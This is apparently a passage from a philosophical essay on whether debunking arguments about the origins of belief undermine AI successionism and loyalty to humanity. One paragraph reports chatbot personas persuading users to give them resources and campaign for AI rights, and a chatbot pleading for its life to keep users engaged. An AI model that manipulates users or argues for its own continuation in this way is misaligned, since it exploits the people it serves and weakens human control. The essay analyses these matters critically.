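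Only the ratio between the two rates matters. An ideology that persuaded people of 90 per cent of all claims, true or false, would be far more successful, but being persuaded by it would still leave the probability at 0.2.

If the engineer had trusted her conviction and become 90 per cent sure, learning that it came from the first kind of process should bring her back to 20 per cent. A drop this large may feel like a refutation, but she has no reason to go any lower, and someone who had started at 70 per cent should return to 70. Someone who already leaned towards successionism for other reasons can therefore remain a successionist after the debunking.

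The process would lower the probability below its starting point only if it produced the belief more often when the belief was false than when it was true. If it did so 60 per cent of the time when the belief was false and 30 per cent when it was true, being persuaded would lower the probability from 0.2 to about 0.11. Guilt might conceivably work like this, since people whose work is harmless have less need of an excuse. But engineers respond to what they have heard and feared about succession, so a critic would have to show that their discomfort depends on how bad succession would really be.

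### Setting out for Bermuda

It is much less clear what it would mean for anything to track the truth about whether machines should replace people than what it means for eyesight to track the position of a chair, which is fairly clear. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) raises this problem for moral realists, who hold that some moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Natural selection has strongly influenced what humans value. Nearly everyone thinks their own survival and their children's welfare are worth promoting, and ancestors who thought otherwise would have left few descendants.

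A realist has to explain how evolution's influence on our moral beliefs relates to the moral truth. If the two are unrelated, anyone whose moral beliefs are true is right only by luck, like a sailor who reaches Bermuda by letting the wind and tides decide the course. The realist can instead claim that evolution favoured ancestors who could recognize moral truths. Street thinks a simpler explanation is better. The feeling that one ought to feed one's young helps an animal survive by getting it to act, just as a reflex does when it pulls a hand away from a hot surface. The feeling has this effect whether or not there is a moral truth for it to match.

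Street argues that people can't rely on thinking to correct evolution's influence on their values, because they have to judge some values by others that evolution has also influenced. She compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

If a few years in one industry are the only influence on the engineer's views on succession, she is better off than Street's sailors. She still has values she learned as a child, and friends who work in hospitals and schools. She has some reason to suspect her acceptance of human extinction if she acquired it a month after joining the company and it conflicts with nearly everything else she cares about.

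Debunking also seems to need moral realism, as Kahane argues. If people's deepest concerns are what make things valuable, those concerns can't be mistaken, because there is no independent moral truth for them to match. A successionist wouldn't protect all her beliefs, though, if she tried to escape debunking by denying that there are independent moral truths. Street describes one such view, on which a person's reasons depend on what she would judge after making all her judgements consistent. The engineer could still be wrong about succession on that view. If she would give up her belief as soon as she noticed that guilt was keeping it in place, it isn't one of the judgements that determine what she has reason to do.

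Another problem is how to describe the process that formed the belief. Srinivasan imagines a critic who says she holds her feminist views only because of left-wing indoctrination. She answers that she formed them by reflecting on women's experiences with the help of feminist theory, and the critic complains that this answer assumes feminism is right. A successionist could have the same argument with a critic who says she absorbed the opinions of an AI company, while she says she thought carefully about what minds are. In the numerical example, the critic would put the two rates at 60 and 60 per cent, and the successionist would put them at 60 and 30. Srinivasan thinks there is no neutral way to decide, and she and White both doubt that an origin indifferent to truth is enough to show that someone lacks knowledge.

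She adds that the critic's principles have origins too. Philosophers who trained at Oxford in recent years are more likely than others to accept the theory of knowledge on which she thinks the critic's best argument relies. If it were enough to object "you would have believed something else if you had studied elsewhere", the critic would have to give up that theory as well. A useful debunking argument therefore needs specific evidence that the process that produced the belief was unconnected to the truth, as there is with the coin.

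The engineer might also say she was lucky in where she worked. Srinivasan calls this genealogical luck, and it can be real. People born after Darwin can know that living things only look designed, whereas the theologian William Paley, who died before Darwin was born, could not. Paley would probably have changed his mind if he had seen Darwin's evidence. But Critch has worked on AI for years and is trying to prevent succession, so seeing the machines up close doesn't persuade everyone.

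### Arguments that anyone can check

The thermodynamic argument for succession fails on its merits, so critics don't need to discredit it by its origin. Verdon's conclusion does not follow from England's equation, and even if it did, it would not follow that people should promote what physics favours. A reader can establish both points without knowing Verdon's motives. Both points also apply to everyone who uses the argument, whereas a critic who appeals to origins has to look at how each person came to the belief, because people reach the same view in different ways.

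Refuting an argument doesn't show that its conclusion is false. Verdon's claim about the universe is mistaken as he states it, but it doesn't follow that succession would be bad. Someone whose credence in the conclusion rose from 0.2 to 0.5 because of the physics should go back to 0.2. A successful debunking would have the same effect, but it is much harder to carry out.

Readers can also answer Land's arguments about intelligence without mentioning his life in the 1990s. But Land himself appealed to origins when he traced everything of value to natural selection and treated this as a point in its favour. The philosopher Bernard Williams called such histories "vindicatory", because they are supposed to make what they explain look better. If Street is right that selection favours whatever helps creatures reproduce, the fact that selection produced a value is no more a reason to accept the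 value than to reject it.

The belief that succession is inevitable can combine a prediction that it will happen with approval of it. Kulveit thinks people feel pressure to be on the winning side of history. This pressure gives them a motive to work out who will win, so it might even help them predict the future, but it gives them no information about whether the winners ought to win. A successionist who approves of succession because of this pressure should therefore drop the approval and keep whatever evidence she has for the prediction.

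Kulveit also advises immediate scepticism toward anyone who claims to understand the arc of history, because every genocidal ideology has made the same claim. This is a looser kind of argument from origins, and it is weaker than it sounds. Its strength depends on what share of the ideologies that make the claim are genocidal. Suppose that 5 of 100 ideologies are genocidal, and that all 5 make the claim, as do 45 of the other 95. An ideology that makes the claim would then have a 10 per cent chance of being genocidal, compared with 5 per cent for ideologies in general. That is a good reason to be careful with the claim, but most of the ideologies that made it would still not be genocidal.

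### The builder's guilt

Relief from guilt is a much better candidate for debunking. Kahane gives the example of a doting mother who admires whatever her son does. Because she would have admired him just as much for doing the opposite, her admiration is no evidence that he behaved well. Likewise, an engineer who needs to think well of her work can take the same comfort from successionism whether succession would be wonderful or terrible. If that need is all that persuaded her, her conviction is no evidence that succession would be good.

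It is hard to show that the appeal of accelerationist or techno-optimist ideology is all that persuaded someone. Kulveit says that these ideologies spread more because they relieve tension than because they are true or morally sound, but he offers no test of this.

An engineer who isn't sure about her own motives can still keep some of her confidence in a claim. Suppose she thinks guilt and honest reflection are equally likely to have shaped her judgment. Guilt would persuade her 60 per cent of the time whether the claim was true or false, while honest reflection would persuade her 60 per cent of the time if it was true and 30 per cent if it was false. On average, she would come to believe the claim 60 per cent of the time if it was true and 45 per cent if it was false. If she had first given the claim a probability of 0.2, being persuaded would raise it to 0.25, compared with about 0.33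 if she knew that only honest reflection had shaped her judgment.

Readers also objected to Kulveit's approach. He says he will explain why successionism spreads regardless of whether it is true, yet in the same post he calls successionist ideologies "both false and dangerous". Someone who thinks a view is false will naturally look for causes other than good reasons, while someone who thinks it is true is more likely to say that people understood the arguments. Kulveit's opinion of successionism may therefore be influencing his account of its causes, and he can't then use that account as independent evidence against it. One could give a similar account of people who fear AI, some of whom may enjoy feeling that they know a terrible secret.

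A defender could answer that hardly any philosophers endorse the forms of successionism Kulveit describes, and that people with philosophical training quickly find mistakes in them, so it is reasonable to ask why clever people believe them. This is fair, but in that case the mistakes count against successionism, and the psychology only explains why people missed them. People also accept bad arguments for more ordinary reasons, such as being in a hurry or trusting a friend.

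Debunking a belief by pointing to its origin would be most useful where the arguments for and against it are evenly balanced. The critic then needs evidence about the belief's causes that a person who leans toward successionism could also accept, such as a finding that engineers lose interest in succession once they leave the industry.

Kulveit hopes that awareness of the pressure will give people some protection. He advises them to pause and reflect when an idea resolves their discomfort about AI with surprising elegance, and especially when it makes them the hero. This is good advice about when to check a belief, but it doesn't establish whether the belief is true. A flattering belief can be true, such as a surgeon's belief that she saves lives. Critics can hold flattering beliefs too, such as the belief that they have seen through the self-deception of everyone at OpenAI.

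### What the agreement of experts is worth

Ballantyne (2015) observes in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* that most of what people believe comes from the word of others. The causes of the engineer's belief therefore matter to people who have never met her. Someone outside the industry might hear that many AI researchers are at peace with succession and conclude that these researchers must know something outsiders don't.

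The researchers' agreement would be some evidence for this view if each had reached it separately by thinking about it. But if they all had the same motive, the agreement of a hundred might be little more evidence than the opinion of one. The philosopher Derek Parfit similarly argues that an attitude may be justified even if evolution produced it. But the fact that everyone shares it is then no reason to think it is justified, he says, because everyone would have shared it either way.

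Selection can produce agreement too. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any pleasant experience they wanted, and philosophers widely regard most people's reluctance to plug in as decisive evidence that pleasure isn't all that matters. Kahane cites the philosopher Tim Mulgan's suspicion that many undergraduates find the example unconvincing but that few of them become philosophers. The consensus may therefore partly reflect which students stayed in philosophy.

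AI companies may work in the same way. Suppose that 20 of 100 new recruits accept succession and 80 don't, and that 40 of those 80 soon resign because the work troubles them. The share who accept it rises from 20 per cent to a third, although nobody has changed their mind. The increase is therefore not evidence that working on AI teaches people the merits of succession. The 20 who accepted it from the start may still have had good reasons, but an outsider would have to ask them to find out.

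### Reasons that survive

Some people reach successionism by thinking about digital minds. They start from the premise that a machine's suffering would matter whatever the machine was made of, which doesn't depend on entropy, the direction of history or anyone's need for comfort. Even if an engineer went looking for this argument because she felt guilty, a nurse with no connection to AI could still check it. Kulveit himself calls it unsound to flatly deny that AIs could matter morally.

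Some people who believe AI has moral worth lack such reasons. Kulveit notes that some personas of ChatGPT's 4o model have already persuaded people to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights. He warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. If a chatbot has learned to plead for its life because pleading keeps users talking, it would plead whether or not it felt anything. A user whose only evidence is the pleading is like someone who had a 60 per cent chance of being persuaded whether or not the claim was true, and she should return to the view she held before the conversation.

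Even the better argument supports only caring about machines as well as people, so the case for succession would need a further argument. Kulveit accuses successionists of switching between the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable and the bolder claim that the succession likely to happen if nobody prevents it would be good. Someone can have excellent reasons for the modest claim and still think that the machines companies are now racing to build would be terrible successors.

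Another argument that debunking does not refute is about risk. Humanity might destroy itself with engineered diseases or nuclear weapons even if nobody built a powerful AI. A successionist could argue that creating minds that can protect themselves is better than risking a solar system with no intelligent life. Answering this requires estimating how likely people are to survive without AI and asking whether a surviving intelligence would be worth anything if it felt nothing, neither of which depends on who employs the successionist.

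Reasons eventually run out, however. If someone asks why suffering is bad, there may be no more basic reason to give. Kahane thinks debunking matters most here, because a belief that rests only on an intuition has no support if the intuition turns out to be worthless. Some of Verdon's followers may have only an intuition to support his belief that more intelligence is the ultimate good. If a person has spent ten years in a profession that rewards intelligence above everything else, and can say only that its supreme value seems obvious, she has some reason to wonder whether it would seem obvious if she had spent those years caring for her grandchildren.

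### Wanting without believing

Some successionists may want machines to inherit the universe, or not mind if they do, without making any claim. A want isn't true or false, so it can't fail to track the truth the way a belief can. A man who learns that he likes the smell of diesel because it reminds him of his father's garage hasn't made a mistake and has no reason to stop liking it.

Parfit thinks an evolutionary explanation of an attitude counts neither for nor against it. For example, people would rather have had a painful operation yesterday than face a shorter and less painful one tomorrow. This preference probably evolved because creatures can avoid future pain but not past pain. Parfit thinks the preference is irrational, but not because of where it came from. Kahane agrees that a debunking argument can't show that an attitude is unjustified. He adds that it can show that someone is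 unjustified in *believing* her attitude is justified, which matters because people often hold that belief too.

Street counts desires, feelings of approval and moral judgements together as evaluative attitudes, all of which natural selection has influenced. But she worries specifically that people's judgements about what is good may be mostly false, and a desire on its own cannot be false.

Learning where a desire came from can still change it. Many desires depend on beliefs. If the engineer wants machines to inherit the world because she thinks they will enjoy it, undermining that belief removes her reason for wanting it. She may also find that she doesn't want to be someone who looks forward to human extinction because doing so eases her conscience. This wouldn't refute her, but it would give her a reason of her own to resist the desire.

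The researcher at the New York symposium who said he was okay with human extinction may only have been reporting how he felt. An attitude like his is safe from debunking only as long as he doesn't expect other people to go along with it. Once he says that they ought to accept extinction, or acts as though their objections don't count, he is relying on a claim that he has to justify, because people who don't share his feelings have no reason to be bound by them.

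### Whom the belief serves

Critics who call successionism an ideology sometimes mean instead that it is useful to powerful people. The Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists, practised ideology critique, which aimed to free people from beliefs that kept capitalist society in place by showing that the beliefs were also defective. According to Srinivasan, the French philosopher Michel Foucault set aside whether a way of thinking is true and asked what it does, such as whose power it supports and which possibilities it rules out.

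One of Srinivasan's examples is the historian Samuel Moyn's account of human rights. Moyn argues that talk of human rights became popular from the 1970s partly because it helped to justify Western intervention abroad, while global inequality grew unchecked. The philosopher John Tasioulas replied that one might as well blame justice or love for not having done enough to improve the world. Srinivasan thinks this misses Moyn's point, which is that the idea succeeded partly because powerful people could use it to justify what they did, not that the idea is to blame for people's failure to live up to it.

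The belief that nobody can prevent machines from replacing people is convenient for an AI company's owners, whether or not they hold it. It implies that nobody at the company is to blame if this happens, and that governments have no reason to restrain the company.

A belief's usefulness can't explain why people hold it unless something connects the two. Sometimes the connection is deliberate, as when a company pays for advertisements. Otherwise there has to be some kind of selection. A company that promotes staff who don't object to its plans will gradually fill its senior posts with people who find those plans acceptable, even if no one intends this.

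This explains resignation better than it explains enthusiasm. A company gains when its staff and critics think resistance is useless, but it gains very little when an employee tells a reporter that human extinction would be fine, because such remarks alarm customers and legislators. Open successionism may therefore embarrass the industry, even though the industry benefits from the sense of inevitability around it.

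Srinivasan's reading of Nietzsche suggests also looking at how people rename things to change their moral appearance. In the *Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Nietzsche mocks the weak for manufacturing ideals this way, calling cowardice patience and submission obedience. Roman teachers of rhetoric called this technique *paradiastole*. Successionists use it when they call machines our children, or call concern for one's own species a prejudice. Their opponents use it too when they describe any transfer of decisions to AI as surrender. Neither side's vocabulary shows that its view is right, but it helps to restate a proposal in plain terms, for instance that AI systems would own the farmland and no people would be alive.

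This bears on who should act on a successionist's belief, but not on whether the belief is true. Srinivasan is untroubled when people at the bottom of a society claim to see something that others miss, as workers may notice exploitation where their employer sees a fair exchange. She is more worried when the powerful are sure that their position has given them the truth, because such people have often used that certainty to justify ruling others. Even if a world of machines would contain more happiness than a world of people, some of those saying so would own the machines, and they would be deciding for eight billion people without asking them.

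## Whether the same argument discredits loyalty to humanity

A successionist can apply the same debunking argument to loyalty to humanity. Everyone who wants humanity to continue is human, and their ancestors survived partly by favouring their own kind. People would therefore feel that humans matter more than other minds whether or not it was true. If an engineer should distrust her successionism because it comforts her, everyone else should distrust their loyalty to humanity because it helped their ancestors leave descendants.

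Successionists already make roughly this argument. Land attributed objections to his view to human-centred fear, and Verdon compared them to geocentrism. Vox reports that at the New York symposium, Faggella contrasted asking cosmic questions with tying people's moral aspirations to "23 chromosomes". When Page accused Musk of speciesism, Musk accepted the description without shame, replying, according to *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), "Well, yes, I am pro-human".

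### From tribes to species

Philosophers have mostly developed this argument in defence of animals. In *Speciesism and Tribalism*, François Jaquet tries to debunk the belief that human interests matter more than the similar interests of other animals. He traces it to tribalism, an evolved tendency to favour members of one's own group. People notice which groups matter around them, sort individuals by markers such as language or clothing, and favour the insiders. They do this even when the groups have little basis. In a 1973 experiment, Billig and Tajfel openly assigned people to two groups at random and asked them to share out money. The participants cared more about keeping their own group ahead than about how much it received.

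People seem to treat animals as outsiders in the same sense. When Viki and colleagues asked British participants to match names with words such as "wild" or "citizen", the participants linked French names with the animal words more often than they did English names. Jaquet gives two reasons to distrust moral beliefs that come from tribalism. The first is that evolution shaped tribalism, which is Street's worry about human values in general. The second is that tribalism has produced many false beliefs, including racist ones.

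Another explanation, from Jaquet's *A debunking argument against speciesism*, is that believing animals matter much less relieves a conflict for people who eat meat, most of whom think it wrong to harm animals unnecessarily. Kulveit explains successionism among AI engineers in almost the same way. Readers who think his explanation undermines successionism may have a similar reason to doubt their own view of animals.

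Even if both explanations are correct, they give successionists only limited support. Like Verdon's comparison with geocentrism, they may give people a reason to care more about other minds, but not to care less about humans. Tribalism also usually sets people against one another. For most of history the outsiders were neighboring groups of humans, and the idea that every human matters had to overcome that hostility. Tribalism may explain why many people don't extend their concern beyond humans, but not why they came to care about all humans.

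### The debunker's own values

Jaquet quotes Kahane's warning that anyone who dismisses a belief because of its causes should first check that similar causes did not shape their own beliefs. Successionists want the future to contain happiness, consciousness or intelligence. But creatures that enjoyed food and hated injury left more descendants, so evolution explains the belief that pleasure is good at least as well as it explains loyalty to humans. If an evolved origin discredits a value, it also undermines the reason for wanting a universe full of blissful machines.

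The successionist's best answer is that anyone in pain can tell directly that it is bad, however the capacity for pain arose, while nobody can tell in the same way that humans are especially important. This may be right, but it supports concern for people as much as for machines, and it does not help successionists who value intelligence or growth.

The economist Robin Hanson draws the opposite lesson from evolution. In a passage quoted in *The penalty of Adams* (Ćirković, 2026), he says that AIs will literally be our descendants, and that natural selection favours instincts to support one's descendants even when they are strange. But natural selection favours the spread of genes, and AIs carry none. A successionist also can't consistently argue both that love of humanity is suspect because it evolved and that love of machines is sound because evolution would favour it.

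### No licence from the universe

In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams defends loyalty to humanity. He says that people who favour humans need only mean that humans are more important *to us*, not that they matter more from every point of view. In his view, nothing is important to the universe itself, because things are important only from some point of view and the universe doesn't have one.

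This also answers people who feel insignificant because the universe is so large. If there is no cosmic scale of importance, humans cannot be near the bottom of it. Williams recalls that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey said he was less impressed than his friends by the size of the universe.

He then considers whether favouring humans is a prejudice like racism. When racists had to justify themselves, they falsely claimed that other races were less intelligent or less moral. But when people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send help simply because those inside are human, without asking how clever they are.

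Peter Singer would base moral concern on qualities such as self-awareness instead of on being human. Williams asks why those qualities should count if being human doesn't. If they count because people value them, then being human should count too, because people also value human beings. The alternative is to say that a universe containing self-aware beings is better in itself, as if our favourite qualities were "being cheered on by the universe". Verdon says something very close to this when he speaks of the will of the universe.

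Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, concludes that someone who values sentience but not humanity has no firmer foundation than someone who values both. The philosopher Julian Savulescu objects that if reasons depend on what people care about, any attitude could be justified, and parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to care. Grau answers that a person also has reasons based on what she could come to care about by reasoning well from her existing concerns. An indifferent father may therefore have reasons to care about his children that he hasn't noticed. Savulescu could still point to a father who wouldn't come to care however well he reasoned.

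A successionist can use the same defence. Some people sincerely feel no more attached to the humans of ten thousand years from now than to an AI civilization of the same date, and don't think of either as "us". If value depends on the attitudes of those who do the valuing, there is no independent truth that either loyalty to humanity or these people's indifference could get wrong. Williams's argument therefore doesn't show that they are mistaken, as long as their indifference survives honest reflection. Vox's reporter answers successionists similarly, writing that value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us", but a conscious machine could say the same about itself.

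### Kind aliens

Williams tests his view by imagining aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and better than humans at running peaceful societies. They offer to painlessly remove our prejudices and the parts of our cultures that cause trouble. Some people collaborate, while others resist under the banner "Defend humanity". The resisters appeal to loyalty to their species, much as Basque separatists appeal to loyalty to the Basques.

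Suppose the aliens decide that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. A person who has renounced every human prejudice can't rule out that her reluctance to agree is another one. Williams thinks "Which side are you on?" is the only question left.

Singer answered that he would be on the side that does what is right. In the reply that Grau quotes, he calls it far-fetched that a fair and far-sighted judge would ever find our removal necessary, but says that people should accept the verdict if one did. Savulescu allows people to resist out of self-interest, but thinks they might have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line". Neither relies on thermodynamics or Land's ideas, so ordinary impartial ethics can also lead people to accept succession if the successors are good enough.

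AI weakens one part of Williams's case. He thinks favouring humans differs from racism partly because no other creature on Earth can argue back, so the only question about animals is how people should treat them. He adds that anyone who took this attitude to the aliens would be seriously underestimating the problem. AI systems already argue fluently, and if one also had a point of view, "it isn't human" would start to sound more like the excuses he condemns.

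But the aliens already exist, whereas people can still decide whether to build their successors. A machine that nobody builds does not suffer or die. Some utilitarians would count the happiness it would have had as a loss, but a living person whom others plan to remove has a much stronger complaint than a machine that never existed.

### Old attachments and new doctrines

Loyalty to humanity is far older and more common than successionism. Its popularity is little evidence that it is correct, as Parfit's point about evolved attitudes implies. Its age is also little evidence, because slavery had defenders for thousands of years. The critic Adam Kirsch makes this comparison with slavery in The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*, adapted from his 2023 book *The Revolt Against Humanity*. He is answering the bioethicist Leon Kass, who holds that revulsion at something like cloning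 can express a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. Charles Rubin, who reviewed the book in The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, replies that Kass meant revulsion to start people thinking, not to replace thinking.

A better test is whether an attachment survives after people think about its origins. Parents who learn why evolution favours loving one's children don't usually love theirs any less. Many people also remain loyal to humanity while knowing that this loyalty has evolutionary roots. Acceptance of human extinction might pass this test too, but few people have yet held that view through parenthood, a serious illness or a change of job.

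Critics also say that successionists in the industry have a stake in their doctrine. Everyone who defends humanity has a stake too, since they want to stay alive, but the two stakes don't have the same moral standing. Williams quotes the nineteenth-century philosopher Max Stirner, who said that against an attacking tiger he defends "not my right, but myself". Nobody expects a person in that position to be impartial. An engineer's salary and peace of mind give her no comparable claim against the people her work might replace.

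### Plastic trees

Successionists often ask what exactly people value about humanity, and then promise more of it. The same kind of offer sounds strange when it is about a forest. Suppose a man proposes to replace the forest a woman is walking in with plastic trees and mechanical birds. She says she likes real plants because they grow, smell good, shelter insects and rustle in the wind. He promises plastic ones that will do more of all four, and calls her attachment to real plants backward. As with the robot meant to replace the old dog, her list leaves out part of what she values.

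The man may have chosen a bad forest. The one she is walking in is probably not original, because loggers have cut most of America's old forests, including about 96 per cent of the old-growth redwoods on the West Coast. If he offered her enormous trees with gardens growing high in their branches, peaches and walnuts to pick, mushrooms that lit the paths at night, no ticks, and bears that never attacked anyone, she might be delighted. That would mean she had objected only to getting a forest she thought worse, rather than to replacement itself.

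This reply defeats the claim that any successor to humanity must be worse than humanity. But the walker judges the new forest and gets to walk in it. In a succession, people are in the position of the trees as well as the walker. The walker would also probably want to keep the old forests alongside the new one, at least until she had spent a few years in it.

Someone might come to prefer an AI heir by his own standards. After decades with a wise and affectionate AI companion, a man might leave it his house instead of having children. If he expects to feel this way in fifty years, he has a reason to agree now only so far as he expects to reach that view by good judgement. He could also predict that a month of heroin would make him want more, and that is a reason to refuse the first dose. Even if his judgement is good, it does not settle who his neighbours' heirs should be.

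### A place of one's own

Some opponents of succession refuse to justify humanity's existence. They hold that people have a right to their own place in the world, and may protect themselves, raise children and pursue their own aims without proving that doing so is the best use of the available matter.

A right to one's place protects people better than giving their interests extra weight, because the right holds however many machines there are. If each person counted for as much as a thousand machines, eight billion people would still count for less than nine trillion machines.

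But others can claim the same right. The founders of an AI company could say that building AI is their aim and that they needn't listen to arguments against it. An AI could claim the whole solar system. If everyone simply pursues their own desires, the strongest will prevail, and the strongest may be machines.

If everyone has an equal right to a place, an AI that seized all the land would violate that right just as a human conqueror would, and so would founders whose machines drove other people out. An AI with interests of its own would need a place too, which is a reason to think carefully before building billions of such AIs.

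This right is less useful against a peaceful takeover like the one Barnett would welcome, because nobody takes anything by force. And because the right belongs to people who are alive, it doesn't explain why humans should still exist in ten thousand years. Anyone who thinks they should must appeal to loyalty to humanity or to some other value.

### Climbing or falling

Many transhumanists deny that they are disloyal to humanity. Kirsch's book sets them beside radical environmentalists who would welcome a planet without people. Both groups expect *Homo sapiens* to disappear, he writes in The American Scholar, but transhumanists think it will disappear "by climbing instead of falling". He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who loves humanity for its capacity to flourish, not because it is *Homo sapiens*. He also quotes the transhumanist Max More, who says human nature has no claim on our allegiance.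 Some transhumanists cite Pico della Mirandola's *Oration on the Dignity of Man* (1496), in which God tells man to fashion himself in whatever form he prefers. If the ability to fashion themselves is what makes people human, they could leave the species behind without being disloyal to it.

Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade who sympathizes with transhumanism, calls Kirsch's symmetry false. He argues that new forms of life need not wipe out old ones. Bacteria survived the arrival of complex cells, and lizards and birds live alongside mammals. Posthumans could likewise share the world with ordinary people, and even if those people eventually disappeared, their values could survive. He also points out that extinction ends all further choices. He pictures humanism, transhumanism and antihumanism as the corners of a triangle, with the first two close together and the third far from both.

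This is a fair defence of people who want humans and posthumans to coexist, but the biology is less comforting than Ćirković suggests. Many of the microbes that oxygen poisons now live only where it doesn't reach, such as in mud and in animals' guts. Williams notes that the other hominids, the species most like ours, have all disappeared, "probably with our assistance". Machines that competed with people for land and energy might wipe us out, as our ancestors probably helped wipe out the Neanderthals.

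Ćirković also thinks that people who become something better while keeping their values have not disappeared in the sense that matters. That may be true of someone who changes gradually over two hundred years, but it is not true of someone who dies and leaves the world to machines that share their values.

According to The New Atlantis, Kirsch concedes that humanists who believe in freedom and reason can't consistently set an arbitrary limit to progress, and in his last sentence he merely hopes that "we" are not born into the final generation. Rubin calls this irresponsible. He argues that people work for a future they won't see because their descendants will benefit from it, and that they would have little reason to do so for superintelligences they couldn't understand.

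A transhumanist could answer that posthumans would be our descendants, and that parents often fail to understand their children. But parents do not usually expect their children to replace everyone else's. Transhumanists can be loyal to humanity if the future they hope for includes people who decline to change. The biologist at the New York symposium, who accepted that only a select group would make it through, does not meet this condition.
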